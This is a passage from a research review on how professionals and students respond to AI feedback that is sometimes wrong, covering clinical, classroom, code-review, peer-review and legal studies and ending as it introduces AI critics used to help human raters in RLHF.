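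The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. Those who could use GPT-4 had it from the start. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to prompting.

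This experiment included a group that worked without AI, and the people who used AI did worse than that group by about 19 points. It tested the 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model may solve the same problem easily.

### Realistic error rates and neglected advice

In the experiments with planted errors, between a quarter and all of the advice was wrong. The AI in a trial with lung pathologists made far fewer mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings, in which the AI's prediction was wrong 120 times, or 2.3%. The pathologists also read cases without AI, so the researchers could check whether using it made them less accurate.

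Such losses occurred in 32 readings (0.6% of all readings). Of these, 12 (0.2% of all readings) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI prediction, which is one harmful adoption for every ten wrong predictions. The AI improved more diagnoses than it worsened, but at the same rates, a laboratory that makes 100,000 assisted readings a year would still have about 230 harmful adoptions.

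Professionals can also err by giving AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with radiologists in which AI predictions did not improve performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated their own information and the AI's as statistically independent.

That second mistake can make agreement with an AI falsely reassuring. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If the same faint shadow always misleads both of them, they agree on every case but are right only 80% of the time. Similarly, an assistant's approval of a figure can falsely reassure a writer if they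 both took it from the same faulty source.

Access to GPT-4 did not measurably improve doctors' reasoning in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. The median score on difficult written cases was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or prompted the model poorly, but the trial did not test either explanation.

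Few of these experiments involve comments on work that someone has already done. One study that comes closer tested AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes during patient visits and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians who had the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the visits (95% interval 6.8% to 18.3%). The reductions were larger, at 21.5% and 19.1%, when two AI models graded the same visits. AI graders may favour the kind of decision that an AI tool recommends, so the doctors' figure is safer to rely on.

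This is a net benefit, and it could include some mistakes that clinicians made because of invalid comments. Those mistakes would be hard to count because the doctors who reviewed the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

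## What students do with real feedback errors

Schools and universities already give students automated feedback on their coursework, and some of it contains errors that researchers didn't plant. Studies of this feedback can measure q, the share that is invalid, which planted-error experiments cannot do.

### How often classroom feedback is wrong

In January 2024, 70 statistics students at LMU Munich took a mock exam on a platform that sent their answers to GPT-4 for feedback, along with the instructor's solutions and scoring guidelines. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) found at least one error in 167 of the 2,389 pieces of feedback (6.99%), an average of more than two flawed pieces per student. They counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student as an error.

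Students who gave wrong answers received most of the flawed feedback. Based on the published totals, about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right ones. These students most needed an explanation, but they were about four times as likely as students who answered correctly to get a flawed one, and they were probably the least able to notice.

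Two of the 38 exercises accounted for 64 of the 167 flawed pieces of feedback. In one, GPT-4 read quartiles from an earlier table although the exam had just introduced a new one. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children. Many students received the same wrong explanation, so comparing feedback with a classmate might only have confirmed it.

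Some errors were easy to spot. Ten students correctly wrote that spending rises by 0.3021 euros, and GPT-4 marked their answer wrong, giving 30 cents as the correct one. A beginner would find it much harder to catch a fluent but mistaken explanation of what an ordinal variable is. Herklotz and colleagues did not record how students reacted to either kind of error.

Programming feedback is easier to check. For *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) collected 6,693 submissions from 215 students in a Python course and released them as the PROGFEED dataset. When a program failed the instructor's tests, the student received a short hint, a test case meant to expose the fault, or no AI feedback. The hints and test cases came from gpt-4o-mini.

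Another model, GPT-4.1, judged 442 of the hints and rated 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. The researchers checked the test cases by running them. Only 66% were valid, meaning that the student's program failed the test and a correct solution passed it. In another 24%, the correct solution failed too, as it would if a test of the page-counting function required two pages instead of three for 21 items at 10 per page. The remaining 10% exposed no fault in the student's program.

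These figures do not show that the model was better at writing hints than at writing test cases. A test case requires the model to give an exact output, but a hint to look again at a loop can help even if the model has not worked out the right answer. The AI judge may also have missed some of the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the hints.

Older tools made more errors than GPT-4 did on the statistics exam. *The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback and Students' Responses to It* (Lavolette, Polio and Kahng, 2015) studied 32 language learners who used Criterion, a program that marks errors in essays with codes. It found that 75% of the codes were correct.

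| Study | System | Feedback | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 | Comments on exam answers | 7% |
| Heickal and Lan | gpt-4o-mini | Hints on failing programs | 2%, plus 5% vague |
| Heickal and Lan | gpt-4o-mini | Test cases | 34% |
| Li and colleagues | Simple statistical model | Marks on explanations of code | About 13% |
| Dey and colleagues | PyrEval | Verdicts on ideas in science essays | 25% |
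| Lavolette and colleagues | Criterion | Error codes on essays | 25% |

All of these systems are weaker than current models, so we can infer little from the rates about the feedback students receive today. The rates also measure different things, and a wrong mark counts as much as a confusing sentence in an otherwise sound explanation.

### Invalid test cases in the Python course

Students who received hints had 2.33 times the odds of eventually producing a correct program as students without AI feedback. If 80% of students would succeed without AI feedback, about 90% would succeed with hints. Test cases made no significant difference overall.

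The average for test cases combines valid and invalid ones. Submissions given valid test cases had the highest average pass rates, and those given either kind of invalid test case did substantially worse. But valid test cases did not reduce the number of further attempts students needed. Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners lack the debugging skills to make good use of a test case even when it correctly exposes a flaw.

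Wrong test cases may have misled students, but hard exercises could produce the same pattern. On a hard exercise, the model is more likely to work out the wrong output and the student is more likely to fail, even if she ignores the test. The researchers randomised the kind of feedback students received, but not whether it was valid, and they treat all their results as associations.

Students in this course also had unusual protection against wrong feedback, because after every submission they saw whether their program passed the instructor's own tests. A student who rewrote correct code to satisfy a wrong AI test would probably see her program fail one of the instructor's tests and could undo the change.

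### Ideas that a program missed or imagined

Dey and colleagues traced errors in feedback through to students' revised essays. Eighth-grade students in the American Midwest designed a roller coaster in a simulation and wrote essays explaining its physics. PyrEval, a language-processing program, searched each essay for six important ideas about height, mass and energy. Students then received a chart with a green tick beside each idea the program found and an orange question mark beside each one it did not find. They knew the chart could be wrong, and it showed a confidence level for each result.

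For 60 students who had revised their essays, the researchers compared PyrEval's 360 verdicts on the first drafts with human coders' judgements. They found 91 errors, including 24 false alarms about ideas that were present and 67 false reassurances about ideas that were missing.

| PyrEval's verdict | Number | Student worked on the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Marked missing, but present (false alarm) | 24 | 22 (92%) |
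| Marked missing, and missing (genuine flag) | 81 | about 58 (72%) |
| Marked present, but missing (false reassurance) | 67 | 15 (22%) |

The figure for genuine flags is calculated from the published totals. PyrEval marked 105 ideas as missing, and students acted on 76.1% of these, or about 80. Subtracting the 22 false alarms they acted on leaves 58 of the 81 genuine flags.

So students followed false alarms at least as often as genuine flags and showed no sign of being able to tell them apart. The 20-point difference could be chance, since there were only 24 false alarms. Students may also have found false alarms easier to act on, because they only had to restate an idea already in their essay rather than add one they might not understand.

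For the same reason, the false alarms may have done little harm. Repeating a correct point makes an essay longer but not wrong. Dey and colleagues recorded whether students worked on an idea, not whether the essay got worse, so their study shows a high rate of acting on invalid feedback (a_i) but not how much harm followed (h).

False reassurance was a bigger problem than the 25% error rate suggests. The drafts were missing 148 ideas in total, and PyrEval marked 67 of them (45%) as present. Students left 78% of those 67 gaps alone, compared with about 28% of the gaps PyrEval flagged.

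Dey and colleagues emphasise that students responded to 92% of false alarms but only 22% of false reassurance. That contrast is weak evidence of misplaced trust, because only a question mark signals that a change is needed. The study also cannot show how much harm the ticks did compared with no feedback, because every student received a chart. In the earlier formula for false reassurance, m₁ is 0.78, but m₀, the rate without feedback, is unknown.

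The researchers also looked for an effect on learning. Among 34 students who had received at least one false tick and taken both physics tests, leaving more of the falsely ticked gaps unrepaired was not significantly related to the final score.

### A wrong answer marked right

Li and colleagues found clearer evidence of harm to learning. They studied an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois in which students describe in plain English what a piece of Python code does. An autograder marks each description right or wrong, and the student sees model answers either way.

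The analysis covered 36 students who took an online survey and 29 whom the researchers interviewed as they worked. The students answered practice questions with feedback, then slightly changed versions of the same questions without it. For example, a "less than" sign might become "greater than". To produce enough feedback errors, the researchers set the marks on four practice questions in advance, so that two were marked right and two wrong whatever the student answered. Some of the errors therefore came from these preset marks rather than from the autograder.

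Because researchers can't randomly assign students to write wrong answers, they drew a diagram of possible causes and effects. The mark could change how long a student reads the feedback, and both could affect whether she realises her answer is wrong. All three could affect her next attempt. The researchers estimated these links with regressions that adjusted for influences such as the student, the question and how confident she was. The estimates are causal only if the regressions adjusted for everything else that mattered.

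The table gives the model's average chance of a correct answer to the changed question.

| Practice answer and its mark | Interview | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong, marked right (false reassurance) | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right, marked right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right, marked wrong (false alarm) | 61.7% | 36.3% |

Marking wrong answers as correct reduced learning in both settings, partly because students spent less time reading the feedback. They spent about 20% less time on it in the interviews, and 32% less in the survey, than when a wrong answer was marked wrong. Students who read for less time were less likely to discover their mistake.

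The mark also had an effect that reading time could not explain. In the survey, students had an estimated 75% chance of recognising a wrong answer as wrong when it was marked wrong, and a 20% chance when it was marked right. The model answers were on the screen in both cases. Some interviewees read them and still said that their own wrong answers were "similar". Of 91 wrong answers that followed false reassurance, 60% repeated the original mistake or contained more errors than before.

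Students were also more prepared for false alarms than for missed mistakes. On average, they thought the autograder marked about a third of right answers wrong and about a tenth of wrong answers right.

In the survey, stronger students (those who expected an A) caught about 18% of false reassurance, compared with 28% for students who expected lower grades. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers and so had less reason to question a mark that agreed with them. Better spellers in the spell-checker experiments had a similar problem with errors the software did not mark.

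Whether false reassurance harms stronger students more depends on how one measures the loss. Stronger students' chance of answering the changed question correctly fell from 45% to 19%, while other students' chance fell from 24% to 11%. The first drop is twice as large in percentage points, but each group's chance fell by a little more than half.

False alarms usually left students' understanding of the code intact. Students answered the changed question wrongly after a false alarm in 23 cases, but in 22 of them the answer still showed a correct grasp of what the code did, and the problem was the wording. After a correct description was marked wrong, one interviewee studied the model answers and concluded that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary. The course required that kind of detail, and the student later got the changed question wrong by leaving out the precise input.

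False alarms reduced learning in the survey but not in the interviews, and neither reading time nor failure to notice the error explains the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that interviewees were protected because they had to explain how they used the feedback and why they thought their answer was right or wrong. That is plausible, but students were not randomly assigned to the two settings, and the survey produced only 19 false alarms.

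### Whether rejecting feedback means spotting errors

Language learners reject a good deal of the automated feedback on their writing, which is reassuring if most of what they reject is wrong.

*L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing* (Ranalli, 2021), a set of case studies, found that students' trust in the grammar checker Grammarly shaped how they engaged with its feedback, whereas earlier studies had credited their proficiency in English. Ranalli, Link and Chukharev-Hudilainen (2016) found that the accuracy of another feedback tool, Criterion, varied considerably between types of error, as did students' ability to use its feedback to correct their writing. An overall acceptance rate would not show either of these differences between error types.

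*Unpacking the Rejection of L2 Students Toward ChatGPT-Generated Feedback* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 computer science students rejected 45.9% of ChatGPT's feedback on their argumentative writing. It gives rejection rates of 58.7% for feedback on content and 41.3% for feedback on language, but these add up to exactly 100%, so they may be shares of the rejected feedback instead.

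In another study by some of the same researchers, *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback* (Ziqi, Xinhua and colleagues, 2026), 45 computer science students at a university in Macao wrote a 250-word essay on whether AI may replace human workers. They then requested feedback from ChatGPT-3.5 and wrote a response to each comment. Of 357 comments, they argued against 22% and ignored 16%. They rejected about 41% of the comments on content and 32% of those on language.

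Neither study scored whether the comments were valid, but the students' reasons for not following them suggest that validity was only one factor. One student complained that ChatGPT had proposed replacing a sentence with the same sentence, which is a sound reason to reject a comment. Another agreed with advice to add detail but did not follow it because the essay would have exceeded the word limit. Students also ignored comments because there were too many or because they were repetitive.

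Of the complaints that the feedback was not useful, 67% were that ChatGPT had misunderstood the writer's meaning, and only 11% were about irrelevant comments or mistakes that were not in the essay. A writer is well placed to notice when a comment changes her meaning, but she may also say that a critic misunderstood her when the critic has found a weak argument.

A rejection rate alone doesn't measure how well students tell right comments from wrong ones. Students who reject 38% of comments may be discerning, indiscriminate or somewhere in between, like the three revisers with the same 74% acceptance rate.

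*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students did not know who had written the comments on their academic writing. They rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and less than 20% of their instructors'. Prejudice against AI cannot explain that difference, so the students were responding to something in the comments themselves. This may have been their accuracy, but also their tone, length or fit with the assignment.

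### What students say about AI feedback

Asking students how they use AI feedback is easier than tracing their revisions, but their answers can be a poor guide to what they do. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* describes an experiment in which students received the same feedback, labeled as coming from either a teacher or an AI. They thought less of the feedback labeled as AI but made significantly more changes to their texts in response to it.

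Reports of errors are also incomplete. Students in the survey by Li and colleagues could click a button to report that the autograder might have made a mistake, but 17 of the 36 later admitted that they had not reported every mistake they noticed. The researchers excluded these students from the analyses of error detection.

In Munich, 93% of the surveyed students rated the feedback useful, although it contained an average of more than two flawed pieces per student. Most of the feedback was sound, so it could still be useful despite the errors. But a student can't report an error she never noticed. If she says she accepts everything an AI suggests, we learn what she intends to do, but not how many of the suggestions were wrong or whether she followed them all.

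### Teaching assistants as a filter

A teacher who checks AI feedback before students see it could remove errors that students would miss. Lu and colleagues tested this arrangement in an economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each item on the marking scheme, their system, FeedbackWriter, used GPT-4o to highlight relevant sentences, judge whether the essay met the requirement and draft a comment. Each comment box started empty, and the assistants could insert, edit or ignore the draft. The researchers randomly assigned class sections to feedback with or without AI suggestions for the first essay, then swapped the two conditions for the second.

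The assistants overturned 2,747 of the AI's judgements, or 11.3%. They averaged 4.74 changes per first draft on the first essay and 0.67 on the second, which had a clearer marking scheme. They said the AI usually erred by being too strict and flagging faults that weren't there. They preferred this to leniency because they found it easier to check a doubtful criticism than to find a fault the AI had missed.

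Many of the assistants' other changes had little to do with errors. They edited 806 comments after inserting them, often to add a hint, point to a particular passage or shorten the text. They adjusted the highlighted sentences only 11 times, since this did not directly affect the final feedback. They had a stronger reason to correct the judgements, because they used these to assign scores.

Some errors still reached students. By GPT-4.1's ratings, about one point in 40 was wrong in the AI-assisted feedback (97.6% accurate), compared with one in 25 in the feedback that assistants wrote without AI (96.0% accurate).

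A less favourable estimate comes from an expert who checked 2,100 of the AI's judgements on a sample of 60 essays and disagreed with 15.4% of them. If the AI was wrong equally often in the judgements the assistants reviewed, the assistants left at least four errors uncorrected in every hundred judgements, even if every change they made was right. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the expert was always correct and that the two sets of judgements were alike.

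Students who received AI-assisted feedback improved their essays by 23 percentage points between drafts, compared with 17 for the others. They did not score significantly higher on a later quiz. They had also received far more comments on their first drafts (for the second essay, about 15 compared with 7.5 for the others), so the extra improvement may partly reflect the amount of feedback.

The scores are also a poor test of whether invalid feedback did harm, because Lu and colleagues graded the essays with the same AI procedure that had judged them for feedback. Suppose the AI wrongly decided that an essay lacked a required point, the assistant agreed, and the student rewrote a sound paragraph to satisfy the comment. The same procedure might then count the harmful change as an improvement. The expert agreed with most of the AI's judgements, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

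No students in the trial received unfiltered AI feedback, so the trial cannot show how much the assistants' checking helped. The assistants spent about as long on each essay with the AI as without it.

Teachers in another study changed much less. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI drafts that 117 teachers had reviewed on a feedback platform. The teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts to students unedited. Half of the teachers changed fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the tenth who edited most changed about two-thirds or more.

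Borchers and colleagues did not check the AI's drafts for accuracy, so many of the unedited drafts may have needed no correction. Teachers had also told the AI whether each answer was right, partly right or wrong before it wrote the feedback, which should have prevented some mistakes. Teachers varied widely in how much they edited. Although they taught different subjects and classes, this variation suggests that whether a wrong comment reaches a student may depend on which teacher reads it first.

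## Workplace records: code review, peer review and court filings

Open-source software projects publish their review comments along with every later change to the code, so researchers can see what thousands of developers did with AI feedback in their ordinary work, without planting errors or recruiting volunteers. But these records rarely show whether a comment was right.

### How an AI comment reaches a developer

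A developer who wants to change a shared program opens a *pull request*, which shows colleagues the proposed changes before anyone merges them into the main code. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the developer can respond by saving further changes, called commits.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a project adds an AI reviewer. Its developers add a short configuration file to the project so that GitHub, the website that hosts the code, runs the reviewer whenever someone opens or updates a pull request. The tool compares the code before and after the change, sends the differences to a language model and posts the model's reply as a comment. Some tools comment on specific lines, while others write one comment about a whole file and the developer has to work out which lines it refers to.

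A reviewer, human or AI, can also put replacement code in a marked block, which the developer can apply directly.

### How researchers infer adoption

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, count a suggestion as adopted if a later commit in the same pull request changes the line in question, the new code is more similar to the suggestion than to the original, nobody reverses the change, and the project merges the pull request.

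They measure similarity as the number of terms that two pieces of code share, divided by the number of terms in the longer one:

s(f₁, f₂) = |f₁ ∩ f₂| / max(|f₁|, |f₂|)

In the earlier page-counting example, the original line has four terms (`return`, `items`, `per_page` and `1`) if we count each word or number once and ignore symbols. The AI reviewer's faulty replacement, `return items // per_page`, has three. If the developer accepts it, the new line has a similarity of 3/3 = 1 to the suggestion and 3/4 = 0.75 to the original, so the suggestion counts as adopted. The measure doesn't distinguish between changes that break the program and changes that repair it.

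She might instead write `return math.ceil(items / per_page)`, which correctly rounds up. This line has five terms and shares three of them with each of the other versions, so both similarities are 0.6. The suggestion therefore counts as unadopted, even if the comment prompted her to rewrite the line.

Sun and colleagues used language models to judge whether developers had acted on a comment. One model picked out the comments that made a specific request, and another decided whether later changes to the file satisfied that request. For 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models' judgments of whether a developer had addressed the comment matched the human labels about 91% of the time. The researchers call a comment "valid" if it is specific and actionable, whether or not it is correct.

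### Adoption in 300 projects

Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects on GitHub. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers. The AI reviewers made so many more suggestions that the adopted totals were nearly equal, at about 14,600 from AI reviewers and 14,500 from human ones.

AI suggestions had lower adoption rates than human suggestions of the same kind, so differences in what AI and human reviewers comment on do not explain the gap. For suggestions that would improve working code, the rates were 16.8% for AI and 59.2% for people. For suggestions about defects, they were 16.7% and 53.7%.

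Sun and colleagues found a similar gap with four older tools. Developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, and 60% of the human ones, partly because the tools' comments often contained no specific request. Among comments that did contain one, developers addressed about 25% of those from the most successful tool and 75% of those from people.

Zhong and colleagues studied why developers did not adopt AI suggestions by examining a random sample of 383 unadopted ones that had received a reply.

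| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% |
| The developer applied a different fix | 24.0% |
| The suggestion was unnecessary or already handled | 16.4% |
| The developer said the problem was fixed, but no matching commit exists | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another approach or style | 10.2% |
| The developer put it off, or the reply was unclear | 9.5% |

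The 28.7% is not the general error rate of AI suggestions. More than 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment, and people may be more likely to reply to a wrong suggestion than to an unimportant one. The sample also leaves out every suggestion that developers adopted, including any harmful ones.

Some of the developers who applied a different fix may have accepted a valid complaint but rejected the wrong fix that came with it. The adoption rate counts these cases as rejections. They could be common, because about 88% of AI comments on human-written code criticised the code and proposed a change without asking a question, compared with 31% of human comments.

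### Scepticism and discrimination

The low adoption rate is evidence that developers are sceptical of AI suggestions, or at least do not apply them automatically. It does not show that they can tell right suggestions from wrong ones, because nobody checked how many of the adopted suggestions were wrong. In the earlier notation,

overall adoption rate = (1 − q)·a_v + q·a_i

and Zhong and colleagues measured only the left-hand side. Suppose 30% of the AI suggestions were invalid. If developers adopted 22.9% of the valid ones and 2% of the invalid ones, the overall rate would be 16.6%, with about 530 harmful adoptions. If they adopted 16.6% of both, the overall rate would be the same, with about 4,400.

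Developers may also have ignored many AI comments without judging them. A human reviewer is harder to ignore, since she can often refuse to approve the change until the developer responds. Human reviewers also know things about a project that an AI reviewer may not, such as which parts have been renamed. Developers adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that passed on this kind of knowledge. Some comments counted as human may also have been written by AI, because people can post AI-written comments from their own accounts.

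Zhong and colleagues also measured how 8,985 adopted suggestions changed the code. One measure was cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program; each added `if` normally increases it by one. On average, the total complexity of a file rose by 0.044 after an AI suggestion and fell by 0.063 after a human one. AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code and human ones 0.09. These differences are statistically significant but small, since about four adopted AI suggestions add one line.

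More complex code is harder to maintain, but it is not necessarily wrong. For example, the page-counting function crashes if `per_page` is zero, and a check to prevent this would add a path through the code. The faulty replacement for that function adds no paths or lines, so a study that measured only size and complexity would record no harm from it.

### Comments that developers marked as resolved

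In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 54,713 comments that three AI tools (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) made in 341 Python projects. They used a simpler measure of how developers respond, counting a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub.

| Study | What counts as a success | AI comments | Human comments |
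|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes satisfied the comment, according to a language model | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code moved closer to the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9% | — |

The rates in the last row are far higher, but they do not show that developers followed most of the comments. People can mark a discussion as resolved after making the change, after deciding against it, or just to clear it from the page. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that resolution is an imperfect sign of usefulness. The studies also covered different projects and tools, which may explain part of the difference.

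The strongest predictor of a useful comment, meaning one that a person had resolved or said they had acted on, was replacement code that the developer could apply directly. Of the comments with replacement code, 75.5% were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without it. After adjustment for other features, such as length and clarity, replacement code multiplied the odds that a comment was useful by 1.62. But all the features together predicted usefulness poorly. Given one useful comment and one that wasn't, the model would rank the useful one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

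Ready-made code saves developers the work of writing a change, but they still have to check it. If people weigh effort against benefit, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, ready-made code could lead them to accept more wrong fixes as well as more right ones. Cynthia and colleagues did not assess whether the resolved comments were correct, so their data cannot show whether developers accepted more of both.

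The researchers also looked at why comments stayed unresolved. Of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 had received a reply, and the researchers read 470 of these discussions. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberately written that way, and in 67 the suggestion was incorrect. In one of the 67, the AI tool warned that a change had removed the steps for setting up Java, a programming language, and would stop the program from building. The developer replied that those steps had never existed.

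The most active fifth of developers in each project wrote 81 of the 112 explanations about design, but only 32 of the 67 replies about incorrect suggestions. Cynthia and colleagues suggest that people may not need deep knowledge of a project to spot an incorrect suggestion. That may be true of the errors people noticed, but the sample would not include a newcomer who applied a wrong suggestion and marked it as resolved.

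### Peer reviewers who received feedback on their reviews

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested AI feedback on peer reviews for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. They randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive it. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system could flag vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could then revise the review or ignore the feedback.

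Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair, because another 3,521 reviews were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they needed no improvement. Even if reviewers updated none of those, they updated 22.4% of all selected reviews, so being selected raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

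Most comments had no visible effect. Another language model estimated that reviewers had used 17.7% of the 69,836 comments they received. Those who revised their reviews used about two-thirds of their comments, and everyone else used none.

Some of the revisions added substance. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer had complained that a paper dealt only with image classification. The AI offered two example questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The questions gave the authors something to answer, but they do not show that the reviewer had thought any further about the paper.

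Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 pairs. Thakkar and colleagues chose pairs in which the reviewer had used more than 60% of the comments, so that figure does not describe revised reviews in general. Updated reviews also grew by about 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that length strongly influences people's judgments of review quality.

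The trial did not test what reviewers do with wrong feedback. Before sending feedback, the system ran four automatic tests to check that it was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. None checked whether the feedback was true, although an earlier step asked a language model to remove inaccurate comments.

The design probably also kept the most harmful mistakes rare. If an AI wrongly tells a reviewer that the paper already answers her objection, she may delete a sound criticism. The system had to support such comments with a quotation from the paper, and it seldom made them. Most of its comments asked for more detail. An unnecessary request like this wastes a reviewer's time but is unlikely to make her review wrong.

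For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers about the same system and interviewed nine of them. In the survey, 78.4% said they had intended to revise their review and 56.9% said they had done so. The second figure is about twice the rate in the trial, perhaps because reviewers who had used the feedback were more willing to answer the survey.

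The 19 reviewers who described their changes had mostly added explanations or examples, clarified their wording or given the authors more concrete advice. One wrote that they had changed some language but not their decisions. Of the 11 who explained why they had not revised, several found the feedback redundant or too concerned with wording. One said the AI had misunderstood what the review was asking the authors to do, and another admitted that the reason might be laziness.

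More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (correlation −0.30). The researchers interpret this as resistance to changing a finished review. But experienced reviewers may also have written better reviews that needed fewer changes, or recognised more of the poor suggestions. Choosing between these explanations would require judging the feedback each reviewer received.

### Court filings with invented cases

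Courts check at least some of what professionals submit, and a judge who finds an invented citation may publish an account of how it got there. In *Noland v. Land* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), the lawyer for a woman suing over unpaid wages and commission told the court that he had written the first drafts of his briefs himself and "enhanced" them with ChatGPT. He then ran the results through other AI systems to look for errors, and filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions.

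Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, but the quoted words did not appear in them. One quotation, attributed to a 2011 decision, was about when a party may ask again for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. The decision does not mention summary judgment.

The client would probably have lost anyway, because the court considered her arguments separately and rejected them. It fined the lawyer $10,000 and sent its opinion to the State Bar, which regulates lawyers in California. The court also spent extra time searching for authorities that did not exist. The opposing lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them, although exposing them would have helped their clients.

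It is less certain that ChatGPT made sound briefs worse. The account of the first drafts comes from the lawyer, who also said he had relied on AI to support his citations, and the court said the AI tools had helped draft the briefs. A 2026 case shows why lawyers' accounts of their AI use call for caution. According to Legal Newsline, a lawyer whose brief contained invented citations first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to clean up her prose. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, concluded that AI had drafted "a substantial portion, if not all" of the brief and fined her $2,500.

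Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports another case, in which a lawyer admitted making an existing draft brief worse. He added further citations from ChatGPT and, for the second time, did not check them. He said two close relatives had been in hospital at the time. The judge accepted that the other lawyers on the case had not known what he was doing, so having several lawyers on the brief did not ensure that anyone checked its citations.

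### What court cases leave out

These cases prove that false material can get past a professional who has a strong reason to check for it. They cannot show how often this happens. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* puts the number of such cases in the US federal courts at more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. But

detected cases = filings with false AI material × share that someone detects

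and nobody knows the detection rate. If courts and opponents catch half of these filings, 220 detected cases imply 440 in total. If they catch one in twenty, the total is 4,400. A rise in detected cases could likewise mean that lawyers are making more mistakes, or that judges have started to look for them.

Researchers would also need to know how many filings lawyers revise with AI, including the sound ones, to turn the total into a rate. Counts of court cases also include filings that AI drafted, not just those it helped revise. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), for example, a federal prosecutor used AI to write the draft and did not verify it.

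Invented quotations are also unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up the case and see that the words are missing. Suppose an AI tool, while editing a brief for style, changes "the contract may require notice" to "the contract requires notice". The new sentence contains no false citation, so a judge who disagrees with it will probably think the lawyer misread the contract, and the mistake will never appear in a count of AI errors.

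## Studies of people who check AI output with the help of AI critics

Code repositories and court files seldom show how many of an AI's comments were wrong. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have studied wrong comments in experiments. Most participants were paid raters who judged one model's work using another model's criticism.

These studies address a problem in how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Companies then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook a kind of mistake, training can reward answers that contain it. Raters will probably overlook more mistakes as models take on work that few people can judge unaided. An AI critic could help by pointing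 to a possible flaw, because confirming a bug is usually easier than finding one.

Checking AI output with an AI critic works only if the critique leaves the person better informed. One test is whether someone revises a draft better with the critique than without it. The experiments below mostly asked people to find faults or give a verdict, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether critiques improve revisions.

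### Critiques of summaries

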